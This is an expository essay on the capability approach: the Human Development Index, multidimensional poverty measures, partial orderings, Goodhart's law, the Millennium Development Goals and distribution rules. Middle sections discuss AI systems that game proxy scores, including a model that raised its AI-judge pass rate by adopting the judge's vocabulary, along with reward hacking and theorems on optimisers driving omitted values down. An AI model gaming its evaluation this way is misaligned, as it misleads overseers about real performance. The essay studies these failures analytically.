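The arithmetic and geometric means differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, a point of health always makes up for a point of education, while with the geometric mean the rate depends on the current levels of both. At policy A, where education is low, a small gain in education raises the geometric mean about 2.7 times as much as an equal gain in health.

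The geometric mean also depends on where each scale begins. If the county took 2 as the lowest possible health score and measured from there, A would become (6, 3) and B would become (3, 5). A would now have the higher geometric mean, 4.2 to 3.9, even though neither policy had changed.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known score of this kind is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines national averages for health, education and income. The economist Mahbub ul Haq led the project and asked Sen to help in 1989. Sen describes the index as a "very minimal listing of capabilities", intended to capture a basic quality of life with the statistics then available.

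The current formula first turns each dimension into an index between 0 and 1. Write L for life expectancy at birth, E for the years of schooling a child starting school can expect, M for the average years of schooling among adults, and Y for national income per head in dollars adjusted for prices. Then

Health = (L − 20) / (85 − 20)

Education = (E/18 + M/15) / 2

Income = (ln Y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

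HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

The logarithm makes each extra dollar matter less as a country gets richer. The limits, such as 20 and 85 years, fix the ends of each scale, and a country above an upper limit gets no further credit.

Until 2010 the last step was an arithmetic mean. The Programme changed it so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully compensate for a low score on another. This seems to favour balance, and it would have moved B ahead of A in the county's example, but its effect on the value of a long life in poor countries was less obvious.

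Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, calculated in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) how much extra income per head would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was 51 cents a year for Zimbabwe and about $8,800 a year for Qatar.

The current formula allows the same calculation. A small rise in life expectancy raises the logarithm of the index by 1/[3(L − 20)] per year, and a small rise in income raises it by 1/[3Y ln(Y/100)] per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year of life expectancy in dollars of annual income:

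V = Y ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

For a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, V is about $58. At $50,000 and 80 years, it is about $5,180. If the Programme went back to the arithmetic mean but kept today's limits, a year would be worth roughly a tenth of annual income everywhere, or $102 in the poorer country and $5,090 in the richer one. The geometric mean nearly halves the value of a year of life in the poorer country because it gives more weight to gains in the weaker dimension, which there is income.

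Zimbabwe's price of 51 cents for a year of life was an extreme case, because the country's income of $176 was barely above the $163 that the 2010 formula used as its lower limit. With today's limit of $100, the price would be about $4. But that makes the figure look more arbitrary, since it changes so much with a technical choice about where the scale starts.

Ravallion also found that the index gave schooling a value many times its economic return. But education can matter for reasons that wages do not reflect, which is much of the point of measuring capabilities. His complaint about life expectancy is harder to answer, because a poor country whose health system was collapsing could improve its index with a little economic growth.

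The figure of 51 cents for a year of a Zimbabwean's life follows from decisions about scales and averages that people made for other reasons. Nobody at the United Nations ever judged that a Zimbabwean should accept that trade. This may do little harm in a rough comparison of countries, since nobody is buying years of life at that price. But an optimiser would look for such trades, because they are the easiest way to raise the score.

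### Counting deprivations

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that counts the dimensions in which each person falls below a minimum, rather than averaging across the whole range of achievement. The United Nations Development Programme and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative use it for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which they launched in 2010.

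That index has ten indicators. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets each have 1/18. A person's deprivation score is the total weight of the indicators on which their household falls short, and the index classes them as poor if the score reaches 1/3. Multiplying the share of people who are poor, H, by the average deprivation score among the poor, A, gives the index:

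MPI = H × A

Suppose four people have scores of 0, 5/18, 6/18 and 9/18. The last two are poor, so H, the share of people who are poor, is 1/2. Those two have an average score of 5/12, so the index is 1/2 × 5/12 = 5/24, or about 0.21.

The method has advantages over the Human Development Index for measuring poverty. It starts from each household, so it can show whether the people without schooling are also the people without enough food, which a national average cannot. Achievements above the minimum don't count, so university places for the rich cannot offset hunger among the poor. The method also works with rough categories, such as whether a household has a decent toilet, for which an average would make little sense.

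The index still needs weights, which someone has to choose. It counts undernourishment as much as lacking electricity, clean water and decent sanitation together. The poverty cutoff adds another trade-off. If the person with a deprivation score of 6/18 gains electricity, she falls below the cutoff and no longer counts as poor, so the index falls by 6/72. If the person with a score of 9/18 gains it, the index falls by only 1/72, although he is worse off.

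Counting shortfalls also loses information. With a minimum of 4 in each dimension, the county's policy A has one shortfall and policies B and C have none, so B and C tie even though B is better on both dimensions. That is acceptable in a measure of poverty, which is supposed to ignore gains above the minimum, but it would be a strange way to choose between B and C.

### Maximal and optimal choices

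Both indices produce a complete ranking, but Sen argues that a person can choose sensibly without one. In the abstract of *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he calls one of his reasons "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

His answer is to separate two ideas that economists often run together. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on rational choice, gives the formal versions. Let S be the set of available options. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y" and x ≻ y for "x is better than y". The optimal options are

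B(S) = { x ∈ S | x ≽ y for every y ∈ S }

and the maximal options are

M(S) = { x ∈ S | there is no y ∈ S with y ≻ x }

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Every optimal option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. If the county relies only on the two scores, its maximal policies are A and B, and it has no optimal policy because A and B are unranked against each other.

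Being unranked is different from being tied. Gray uses the example of someone who cannot rank saving a life against winning a large sum of money. If the two were tied, a slightly larger prize would make the money the better option. The person still cannot rank them, so they were not tied. In the county's case, raising B to (5.1, 5.1) would still leave it unranked against A.

No score can represent the county's judgements by giving unranked policies equal numbers. The county judges B better than C but does not rank A against either. A would therefore need the same score as both B and C, which would give B and C equal scores even though B is better.

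Sen illustrates the distinction between optimal and maximal options with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal. Both are maximal, since each is better than starving and neither is worse than the other, so the donkey should eat one of them. Sen therefore defends maximisation in this broad sense but rejects the demand that a chooser first rank every option.

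Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, think this understates how painful incompleteness can be. In their version, an exhausted donkey reaches a crossroads with oats down one road and water down the other. It needs both, and will die whichever road it takes. They also describe a mother of equally talented twins who can pay for only one of them to study music. She could toss a coin, but that seems wrong to her because she wants a reason for how she treats her daughters.

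The starving donkey is a less troubling case for Sen than it looks, since a better method of ranking would not save it either. The mother's case is harder, because telling her that both choices are maximal is correct but barely helps her. When a planner or a machine faces such a choice on other people's behalf, picking one of the maximal options at random may be permissible by Sen's definition, but those who lose out may still have a fair complaint.

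### What an optimiser can do with a partial ordering

A partial ordering can guide some of an optimiser's choices. The optimiser should never choose C while B is available. It can also reduce a long list of options to the maximal ones, then ask someone to choose among them. A system that stopped there would not need a single score. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, points out that a measure of justice need not be a single number, or even numerical.

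The maximal set may be very large. If two policies' scores were random and independent on each dimension, one policy would beat the other on every dimension about half the time with two dimensions, but only once in 512 comparisons with Nussbaum's ten. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so more pairs can be ranked, but a machine that consulted somebody about every unranked pair would still have to ask very often.

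Sen reduces the number of questions by noting that people who disagree about exact weights may still agree on a range. In a passage that Bellanca and Biggeri quote, he imagines a group of people who value one good at anywhere from a fifth to a half as much as another. They can agree on every comparison that comes out the same way across the whole range. In the county example, if health is the first good and r is its relative weight, A scores 8r + 3 and B scores 5r + 5. A wins only if r is greater than 2/3, so everyone in the group prefers B, and they can leave the exact weight undecided. As the range narrows, the ordering usually becomes complete well before only one set of weights is left.

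This method still assumes that adding up weighted scores is the right way to combine them. Suppose the county finds a fourth policy, D, that scores 3 on health and 8 on education. No policy beats B on both dimensions, yet B now loses under every set of weights. It loses to A if health matters more and to D if education does. Someone who values balance could still reasonably choose B. Forcing a complete ranking can therefore add both a rate of exchange between the dimensions and the assumption that this rate stays constant, even though nobody judged either.

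An optimiser that acts one step at a time can also end up with a worse policy than one it gave up. If it accepts any policy that is not worse than the present one, it can go from B to A, and then from A to C. Neither move is for the worse by the county's ordering, but C is worse than B on both dimensions. The optimiser can avoid this by moving only when the new policy is strictly better, or by checking each new policy against a record of those it gave up.

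Repeated choices create a more serious problem. Suppose one department chooses A (8, 3) over B (5, 5), while another chooses a policy scoring (3, 5) over one scoring (8, 4). Each choice is maximal. But if the benefits add up, the two departments together deliver (11, 8) when they could have delivered (13, 9). They waste health and education because they trade one against the other at different rates. This is the best argument for explicit weights, and it is especially strong for a machine that makes thousands of small decisions. Judging whole plans instead of single decisions would also prevent this waste, though several unranked plans would usually remain.

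A critic can object that refusing to complete the ranking only hides the weights, because the county will still choose something. This is partly right, since an official who announces that A and B cannot be ranked and then quietly picks A has favoured health without defending that decision. But the choice does not show that the official had a weight in mind. An observer who assumes weighted addition would infer that health has at least two-fifths of the total weight, when the official may have had no view or may have tossed a coin. Gray makes the general point that one cannot infer a maximiser's preferences from their choices. This is another difficulty for ryancbriggs's plan to learn the value of capabilities from behaviour.

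Sen, by contrast, regards the need for explicit valuation as an advantage of the capability approach, and complains that a mechanical formula hides the judgement. Using income as the standard, for example, means accepting market prices as the weights without discussing them. The Human Development Index supports his point, since its formula was public and most of its readers could still have had no idea that it valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents. An incomplete ranking reveals the weights only if whoever makes the final choice has to say what they gave up and why. Without that requirement, the county would do better to publish a formula, because someone like Ravallion could at least work out what it implies.

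## What happens when a capability measure becomes a target

Ravallion could calculate the price of a year of life implied by the Human Development Index because statisticians record all the inputs to it. Of the index's three parts, long life and schooling are functionings, and income is a means. Capability sets are much harder to record because they consist mostly of lives that people could lead but don't.

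### Inferring what people could have done

Suppose Nora's county wants everyone to be able to take evening classes. Two residents, Peter and Maya, never go. Peter prefers to read at home, while Maya has nobody to look after her children. The attendance register is blank for both. A surveyor could ask whether they could have gone, and some health researchers use such questionnaires. But Maya would have to guess whether a neighbour would have helped if she had asked, and someone who gave up on classes years ago may say she never wanted to take any.

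A simple yes or no also leaves out how likely a person is to succeed if she tries, which Robeyns calls the robustness of a capability. An equally talented man and woman may both be able to have successful careers but have different chances of doing so, and observing how one career turns out won't reveal those chances.

Many empirical studies therefore use functionings as a proxy for capabilities. Robeyns defends this for comparisons between groups. She argues that if one group achieves less than another, we should assume it has fewer capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why its members would choose differently. Peter's taste for reading does not explain why half as many mothers as fathers attend classes. The assumption is safer for some functionings than for others. Hardly anyone chooses to be assaulted, so a difference in assaults almost certainly reflects a difference in capability,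 but a difference in evening class attendance needs more evidence.

Treating fasting and starving as different functionings, as Sen suggests, would make the proxy more informative. But to tell them apart, record-keepers would still have to find out what food was available.

### Compulsion and choice can score the same

People who attend a class were able to attend it, so the county might treat attendance as evidence of capability and set a target of raising it from 40 to 80 per cent. It could run a late bus and a crèche, or stop the benefits of anyone who stays away. If both policies reach 80 per cent, they get the same score, and stopping benefits is probably cheaper.

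Even under the threat, everyone who attends has the capability to attend. But the threat removes from their capability sets every combination in which they keep their benefits and spend the evening at home. The bus and crèche add combinations, including the one Maya lacked.

Compulsion is sometimes justified. Robeyns thinks it right to promote functionings directly for infants, who cannot yet choose, and points out that a child's protection from measles depends on enough other families vaccinating their children. She also allows that a generous welfare state may require residents to learn the main language. It should then treat people who could learn but don't differently from people who can't, which can be hard in practice. Attendance figures don't help distinguish a school attendance law, which may well pass this sort of test, from benefit cuts for missing pottery classes, which would not.

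### An error that only matters when someone chooses by it

Officials can tolerate this problem if they use attendance only to describe the county and few people attend under threat. Using attendance to choose policies is riskier.

Suppose the county has 100 possible schemes and an index that scores 99 of them exactly right, at values between 0 and 8. The remaining scheme relies on threats, and its index score is 9 although its true value is −6. The average error is only 15/100 = 0.15, which is good enough for most descriptive purposes. But an official who always picks the highest-scoring scheme will get −6.

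An index that overstates every scheme by 3 has an average error twenty times as large, but the best scheme still has the highest score. Similarly, Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to a language model's true reward makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged.

A measure used to describe capabilities only has to be accurate to within small errors for the cases that actually occur, but one used to choose between options has to identify the best one, even when they include options nobody would have considered before the score existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general result that a positive correlation between a proxy M and a target V over some existing set of cases does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V.

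This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people start aiming for it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once people used them for control (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the familiar wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

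Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For capability measures, the most important problems are measurement error, omitted dimensions and gaming.

Measurement error causes trouble even when everyone is honest. Write M = G + ξ, where G is a programme's true gain and ξ is the error. If both follow independent bell curves centred on zero, with variances a and b, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for programmes that score above a very high mark m reduces to

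E[G | M > m] ≈ a/(a + b) × m

If the variance of the true gains is three times that of the errors, about three-quarters of a very high score is real and the rest is luck. Choosing high scorers still does good, but the true gains are smaller than the measured ones. Measuring the chosen high scorers again would correct the estimate.

More data would not fix a measure that leaves out a dimension. Suppose an education ministry values enrolment E and learning L equally, and its budget allows any non-negative combination with E² + L² ≤ 50. Its school system is small but good at first, and it rewards officials only for enrolment.

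| Stage | Enrolment | Learning | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Highest enrolment | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

Pursuing the target helps up to the best point, because enrolment gains four points while learning loses only two. Early reviewers would therefore probably recommend pushing harder. After that point, learning falls by four points as enrolment rises by two more, and the last small gain in enrolment eliminates the learning that remains.

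Gaming raises a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. A head teacher whose pay depends on enrolment might register children who never come. Automated systems can do something similar without any intention to cheat. Wahi describes how revising a language model's instructions to adopt an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the model's pass rate with that judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

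### The Millennium Development Goals

The best-documented case of human development measures becoming targets began in 2000, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Millennium Declaration. A year later, officials turned its commitments into the eight Millennium Development Goals, which eventually had 21 targets and 60 indicators, most with a deadline of 2015. The list was meant to "harmonize reporting" on progress. By 2005, the Secretary-General was asking countries to change their poverty strategies to meet the targets on time.

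*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) brings together 11 studies of what followed. Each study examined where one goal or target came from, how it affected policy priorities and ideas about development, and which other indicators might have worked better. The researchers judged the effects by the standards of human rights and the capability approach. They looked mainly at global priorities and did not try to measure what happened in particular countries.

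All 11 studies found that the goals drew attention away from other important objectives. Goal 2 called for universal primary education. The study of this goal found that it sidelined the quality of education, early childhood, adult literacy, secondary schooling and equity, which a 1990 international agreement had also covered. Countries made important progress on total primary enrolment, but it was uneven and still left out the poorest. A child who sits in a crowded class and learns nothing still counts as enrolled. The study traced priorities, not test results, so it is evidence that learning lost attention but doesn't show whether pupils learned less than they otherwise would have.

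The goal for gender equality included only one of the 13 points governments had agreed on in Beijing in 1995. One of the three indicators for child mortality was vaccination against measles, which caused about 4 per cent of deaths among children under five. The hunger target relied on calories and children's weight for their age, which encouraged feeding programmes and supplements more than supporting small farmers or empowering women.

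Many of these omissions had a technical cause. With few exceptions, officials accepted only targets that had agreed indicators and robust data, so they dropped the Declaration's commitments on democracy, free media, minority rights and violence against women. In Sen's terms, these commitments again received zero weight, this time because of the state of the statistics. Two of the researchers add that neglected problems often lack data, so excluding them for that reason deepens the neglect.

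The study of maternal health reports evidence of a rise in coercive population control that may be connected to attempts to meet the goals, though the link is tentative. Such coercion could lower the figure for maternal deaths while violating the reproductive rights that governments had endorsed in Cairo in 1994.

Defenders of the goals reply that they mobilised money and effort, and aid spending supports them to some extent. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues give average yearly commitments by the main donor countries, in millions of 2011 dollars:

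| Purpose | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social services | 15,842 | 30,697 | 46,232 |
| Education | 3,646 | 7,382 | 9,621 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 410 | 2,138 | 5,717 |
| Agriculture | 2,760 | 2,828 | 4,582 |
| Food crops | 161 | 101 | 245 |

Aid for social services nearly tripled, and aid for HIV and related diseases rose fourteenfold. A United Nations team with more than 60 members credited the Millennium Development Goals with building support for development. But HIV campaigners were already winning money and attention before 2001, and they used their influence to get the disease included in the goals. The study of the HIV goal concludes that the target was more a result of the campaign than a cause of its success. Aid for food crops fell in the first years of the hunger target. According to the study of that target, food became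 a top political priority because of the 2008 food crisis.

The same figures weaken the claim that targets took resources away from everything else. Agriculture's share of this aid fell from 7 to 5 per cent, but spending on it rose by two-thirds. The neglected areas mostly missed out on a larger share of the increase, rather than losing existing funding. That may still have been a serious loss compared with a better division of the new money.

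Fukuda-Parr and colleagues accept that the goals helped to make poverty a global priority, but they object to using a short list of numbers as the whole plan. Their conclusion is fair, though none of these comparisons can show what governments would have done without the goals. The 1990s agreements were also broader than the goals, and broad agreements are easier to ignore.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

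People could at least argue about the goals while they were in force, and officials later added some of the missing indicators. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what would happen if an AI system optimised an incomplete score that nobody ever changed.

In this model, each state of the world s has L attributes that a person values, and her utility U(s) rises with each of them. A state is possible only when C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Every attribute has a lower bound. The system has a fixed scoring function that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and it changes the world step by step until the score approaches its highest possible value.

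If this process converges, every attribute the measure omits ends at its lower bound. If one were still above that bound, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the measure includes.

This need not be a disaster, since the bound might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the condition for disaster. Suppose that, for any utility level u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any level of utility, however low, the system will end up at or below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough bound. The condition is also necessary, because without it a system could fully optimise some incomplete score without this guaranteed loss.

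The ministry's table simplifies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website whose value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes cannot sum to more than 100. Whichever two attributes the score includes, optimising it eventually leaves the website worse off than at the start. With only two attributes and a lower bound of zero, the ministry ends just 0.9 points below where it began. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can get worse without limit.

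The theorem depends on several other assumptions. The system must optimise all the way, and the theorem doesn't show how long that takes or when the harm begins. Every omitted attribute must also compete with the ones in the objective. Free speech and clinics hardly compete for money, so a system that maximised health would often have no reason to restrict speech, though it would have one if critics were delaying its clinics.

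Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the bad outcome. The first is to require the system to leave omitted attributes unchanged, so that a suitable score can rise only through a real improvement. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what to protect. The second is to keep revising the score to include whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This improves matters if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and does not prevent them from revising the score. The theorem gives some support to Sen's view, which he held for reasons unrelated to AI, that lists of capabilities should stay open to revision.

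### When optimising a proxy still helps

Later theory has shown that the outcome depends on the kind of error and on how hard the system optimises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution).

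Majka and El-Mhamdi added a benign form. With bell-curve errors like those in the programme example, the score becomes less informative among the highest scorers, but the true gain keeps rising. In their example of the strong form, errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous ones are not very rare, and they tend to be largest where the true gain is small. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the expected gain towards zero. Threats are worrying for this reason, because the schemes that can raise attendance most may do the least for people's options.

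Even modest optimisation causes some loss. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic result that agents shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's model, an AI system with limited resources puts less into whatever its evaluators leave out than the best allocation would. The system can still leave everyone better off than before. Aid to agriculture followed much the same pattern, as the amount of money rose but agriculture's share of aid fell.

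In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about very capable systems. They compare a system that fully optimises a fixed score for outcomes with one that acts without knowing about the world or what people want. The ignorant system is useless but mostly harmless. Under their conditions, the capable one does worse unless its score contains an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension lets a system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real judgements about capabilities generalise better than that, since anyone who knows that hunger is bad in one village can guess that it is bad in the next.

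In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. With even a little information about preferences, optimising a suitable score can do better than the ignorant system, provided that the optimiser stays close enough to its starting behaviour. This is one argument for soft maximisation, which favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest. But the theorem proves only that a suitable score and degree of optimisation exist, not how to find them.

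*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gets closer to a usable rule. If designers know the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under existing behaviour, they can calculate a minimum for the true improvement. This minimum is the proxy reward multiplied by r, minus a penalty that grows as the system departs from that behaviour. The penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²), which is still 0.44 when the correlation is 0.9. A proxy that correlates strongly with the true reward in survey data may therefore not guarantee any true improvement when the system behaves very differently.

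A more accurate proxy is not always a better target. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that a learning system that already produces mediocre outputs often can get stuck on them. Scoring those outputs lower than they deserve can then speed up progress towards good ones. Their proofs cover a simplified learner with a single task and exact feedback, but experiments with language models also suggest that credit for partly correct answers can hold back learning.

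School enrolment is largely a means to learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal can make a system stay there for good. Reaching the final goal earns far more, but the system then earns nothing for a very long time, so staying at the intermediate goal gives a higher average reward. A ministry that pays a little for each enrolled child and a lot for each child who learns to read could face the same problem if enrolling children is quick and teaching them to read takes years.

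Before using such a payment nationally, the ministry would need to try paying some schools and test their pupils' reading separately. Data from schools that were never paid to get more pupils into class can't show what will happen once the payments begin.

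## Sharing capabilities among people: totals, priorities and thresholds

A ministry that could measure exactly how well each child reads would still need a distribution rule to decide which children to help first.

Suppose Nora's county has one grant left and two residents who could use it. On the county's scale of capability, Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, scores 4 and Owen scores 9. The grant could pay for adaptations to Ruth's house, which would raise her score to 5, or for a course that would raise Owen's to 12. The county thinks nobody should score below 5. With Ruth's score first, the choice is between (5, 9) and (4, 12).

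### Four rules for one grant

If the county wants the highest total, it pays for Owen's course, since 4 + 12 = 16 and 5 + 9 = 14. Owen gains more because he can turn the same money into more new opportunities. Sen started from differences like this and argued for giving disabled people more resources, but a county that maximises the total gives Ruth less because of the same difference. Basu and López-Calva recount that Sen objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds in 1979, because maximising total satisfaction gives money to a "pleasure machine" rather than to a disabled person with greater needs.

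The county could instead give priority to the worse off, by making each point count for more when it goes to someone with a low score. A common method is to convert each score x before adding:

g(x) = x^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or ln x when ε = 1

The number ε sets the strength of the priority. At 0, there is no priority and the county compares plain totals. At 1, a small gain for Ruth at 4 counts more than twice as much as the same gain for Owen at 9, but Owen's course still scores slightly higher. Adapting Ruth's house scores higher only when ε is above about 1.3, so officials who all want to favour the worse off could still disagree about this grant.

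Leximin compares the lowest scores first, so under it the county adapts Ruth's house. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs uses leximin in his theory of "real freedom", under which society should give the people with the fewest opportunities as many as it can sustain. He argues that this supports an unconditional basic income. But leximin ranks (4.01, 4.01) above (4, 12), so it would take almost eight points from Owen to give Ruth 0.01. Rawls argued that people would choose to maximise the minimum if they didn't know what position they would have in society. Basu and López-Calva report the economist John Roemer's reply that people would do so only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Someone with an even chance of being Ruth or Owen can expect a score of 8 from the course and 7 from the adaptation, and would have to be fairly cautious to choose the adaptation.

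Under sufficiency, the county tries to bring everyone up to the threshold. Adapting the house leaves two people with at least 5, and the course leaves one.

| Rule | Course (4, 12) | House (5, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 16 | 14 | Course |
| Mild priority (ε = 0.5) | 10.9 | 10.5 | Course |
| Strong priority (ε = 2) | −0.33 | −0.31 | House |
| Leximin (lowest score) | 4 | 5 | House |
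| Sufficiency (people at 5 or more) | 1 | 2 | House |

The county also needs different information for each rule. To maximise the total, it has to know that Owen's gain really is three times the size of Ruth's, which survey answers rarely establish. Ranking the scores is not enough, because replacing every score x with −1/x keeps them in the same order but reverses which total is higher. Leximin requires only a ranking of who is worse off. Sufficiency requires even less, only whether each person has reached the threshold. It is usually much easier to find out whether Ruth can get out of her own front door than to give that ability a score.

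### Nussbaum on tragic choices

Nussbaum treats each central capability as a separate entitlement of each person. A threshold is therefore more than a target to meet as often as possible, and Owen's gains can't make up for Ruth's losses. Suppose the county has already adapted Ruth's house and is now considering undoing the work to spend the money on Owen's course. The total would rise by 2, but the county would be taking away something it owes Ruth.

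Governments can't always avoid leaving somebody below a threshold. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Suppose two people are below the threshold and a county can afford to help only one. Helping the one who will gain more may be right, but on this view it still wrongs the other, and the county can still owe that person something.

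Nussbaum argues that facing the tragic question helps people design a society in which such choices arise less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that a poor single parent who can either hold a job or look after her children may face a tragic choice. A planner calculating net benefit would compare the wages with the care and recommend one of them. Someone who also asked why she had to give up either might think of public childcare, which was never among her options. This is a practical advantage of Nussbaum's view, because a planner who records only the net gain loses the information that would show what to change.

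Nussbaum's view also differs from a rule that maximises the number of people above the threshold. If the county could lift two people above 5 by pushing Ruth below it, the number above the threshold would rise by one. Under that rule, the county would have nothing to regret, but Nussbaum would say that Ruth still has a claim against the county.

### Setting the threshold, and failing to reach it

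According to a critical review in Public Discourse, Nussbaum neither specifies her thresholds nor argues for them in *Creating Capabilities*. She leaves the details to each country, which settles who chooses the thresholds but not how high they should be. In the example, the level affects which project the county chooses. A threshold of 5 favours Ruth. With a threshold of 4, both residents have enough whichever project the county chooses, so the rule gives no answer. Thresholds from 6 to 9 also produce a tie, because Owen reaches them either way and Ruth never does. Only Owen can reach a threshold between 10 and 12, so a county that judges projects by how many people reach the threshold would pay for his course. Raising the minimum from 5 to 10 would therefore shift the county's support from Ruth to Owen.

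Another objection, from *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique* (2009), is that Nussbaum's theory requires a society to spend enormous sums on people who cannot reach the threshold and who gain very little from attempts to raise them towards it. The essay also argues that she takes no principled position on conflicts between people who are all below the threshold. The idea of a threshold does not settle which rule to use in these conflicts. Suppose the threshold is 5, two people score 1 and 4, and the county can give one point to either. If it maximises the number of people at or above the threshold, it chooses (1, 5), but under leximin it chooses (2, 4). If it minimises the total shortfall, the two options tie, because both leave people four points short in total.

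This objection is right that Nussbaum's theory is an incomplete guide to spending, and asking the tragic question doesn't complete it. But the utilitarian alternative is also hard to accept, because the people who gain least from each pound often have the most severe disabilities, and a government that maximises the total will nearly always spend its money on others instead.

Sufficiency also gives no weight to gains and losses above the threshold. It ranks (5, 12), (5, 9) and (5, 5) equally, although Owen is best off in the first and worst off in the last, and the other person is equally well off in all three. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, everything above the threshold is an omitted attribute, so an optimiser with a pure sufficiency objective would use up Owen's advantages whenever that helped somebody below the threshold.

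Nussbaum can reply that her theory covers only what a just society must guarantee, and that governments may pursue other goals once they have secured it. Sen also uses thresholds in a limited way. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that basic capabilities are useful for "deciding on a cut-off point" in studies of poverty, but less useful for ranking living standards. These replies work well for a constitution or a poverty survey, but not for a system whose objective contains only the threshold.

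### Years of sufficient capability

Health economists have had to choose a distribution rule because health services can't afford every treatment. Their usual measure is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people value half as highly counts as 0.5. Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2016) explain in *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations* that the aim is to gain as many QALYs as possible from the budget, whoever receives them. At the time, the English advisory body NICE normally accepted treatments that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra QALY. Health economists had used Sen's criticism of utility to justify measuring health instead, but they still maximised the total.

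The ICECAP-A questionnaire gives them a way to measure capabilities. Its developers interviewed members of the British public about what mattered most in their lives, and identified five capabilities:

- Stability: feeling settled and secure.
- Attachment: having love, friendship and support.
- Autonomy: being independent.
- Achievement: achieving and progressing in life.
- Enjoyment: experiencing enjoyment and pleasure.

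For each ICECAP-A attribute, people choose one of four statements. For attachment, these range from being unable to have any love, friendship and support to being able to have a lot. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* notes that the statements use phrases such as "I am able to" so that they measure capabilities rather than functionings. This should help to distinguish people who live quietly by choice from people who are isolated, though those who have adapted to isolation may still overrate their opportunities.

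To value the answers, researchers showed a sample of British adults imaginary sets of five answers and asked them to pick the best and worst in each set. The resulting scale runs from 0, for someone who gives the lowest answer to every question, to 1, for someone who gives the highest. A year at 1 is a year of full capability, and an economist could maximise the number of such years. The University of Bristol's *Use of ICECAP in decision making* questions whether that is always appropriate, since the capability approach was meant as an alternative to conventional welfare economics.

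In 2015, Mitchell and colleagues proposed counting years of sufficient capability instead. Their method, which borrows from Alkire and Foster's measure of poverty, sets a threshold for each question and gives no extra credit for answers above it. A person who reaches all five thresholds scores 1. They note that many health studies using the capability approach have aimed for sufficiency, but they attribute this mainly to the need to relieve severe deprivation in developing countries, so it is fairly weak support for aiming for sufficiency in Britain.

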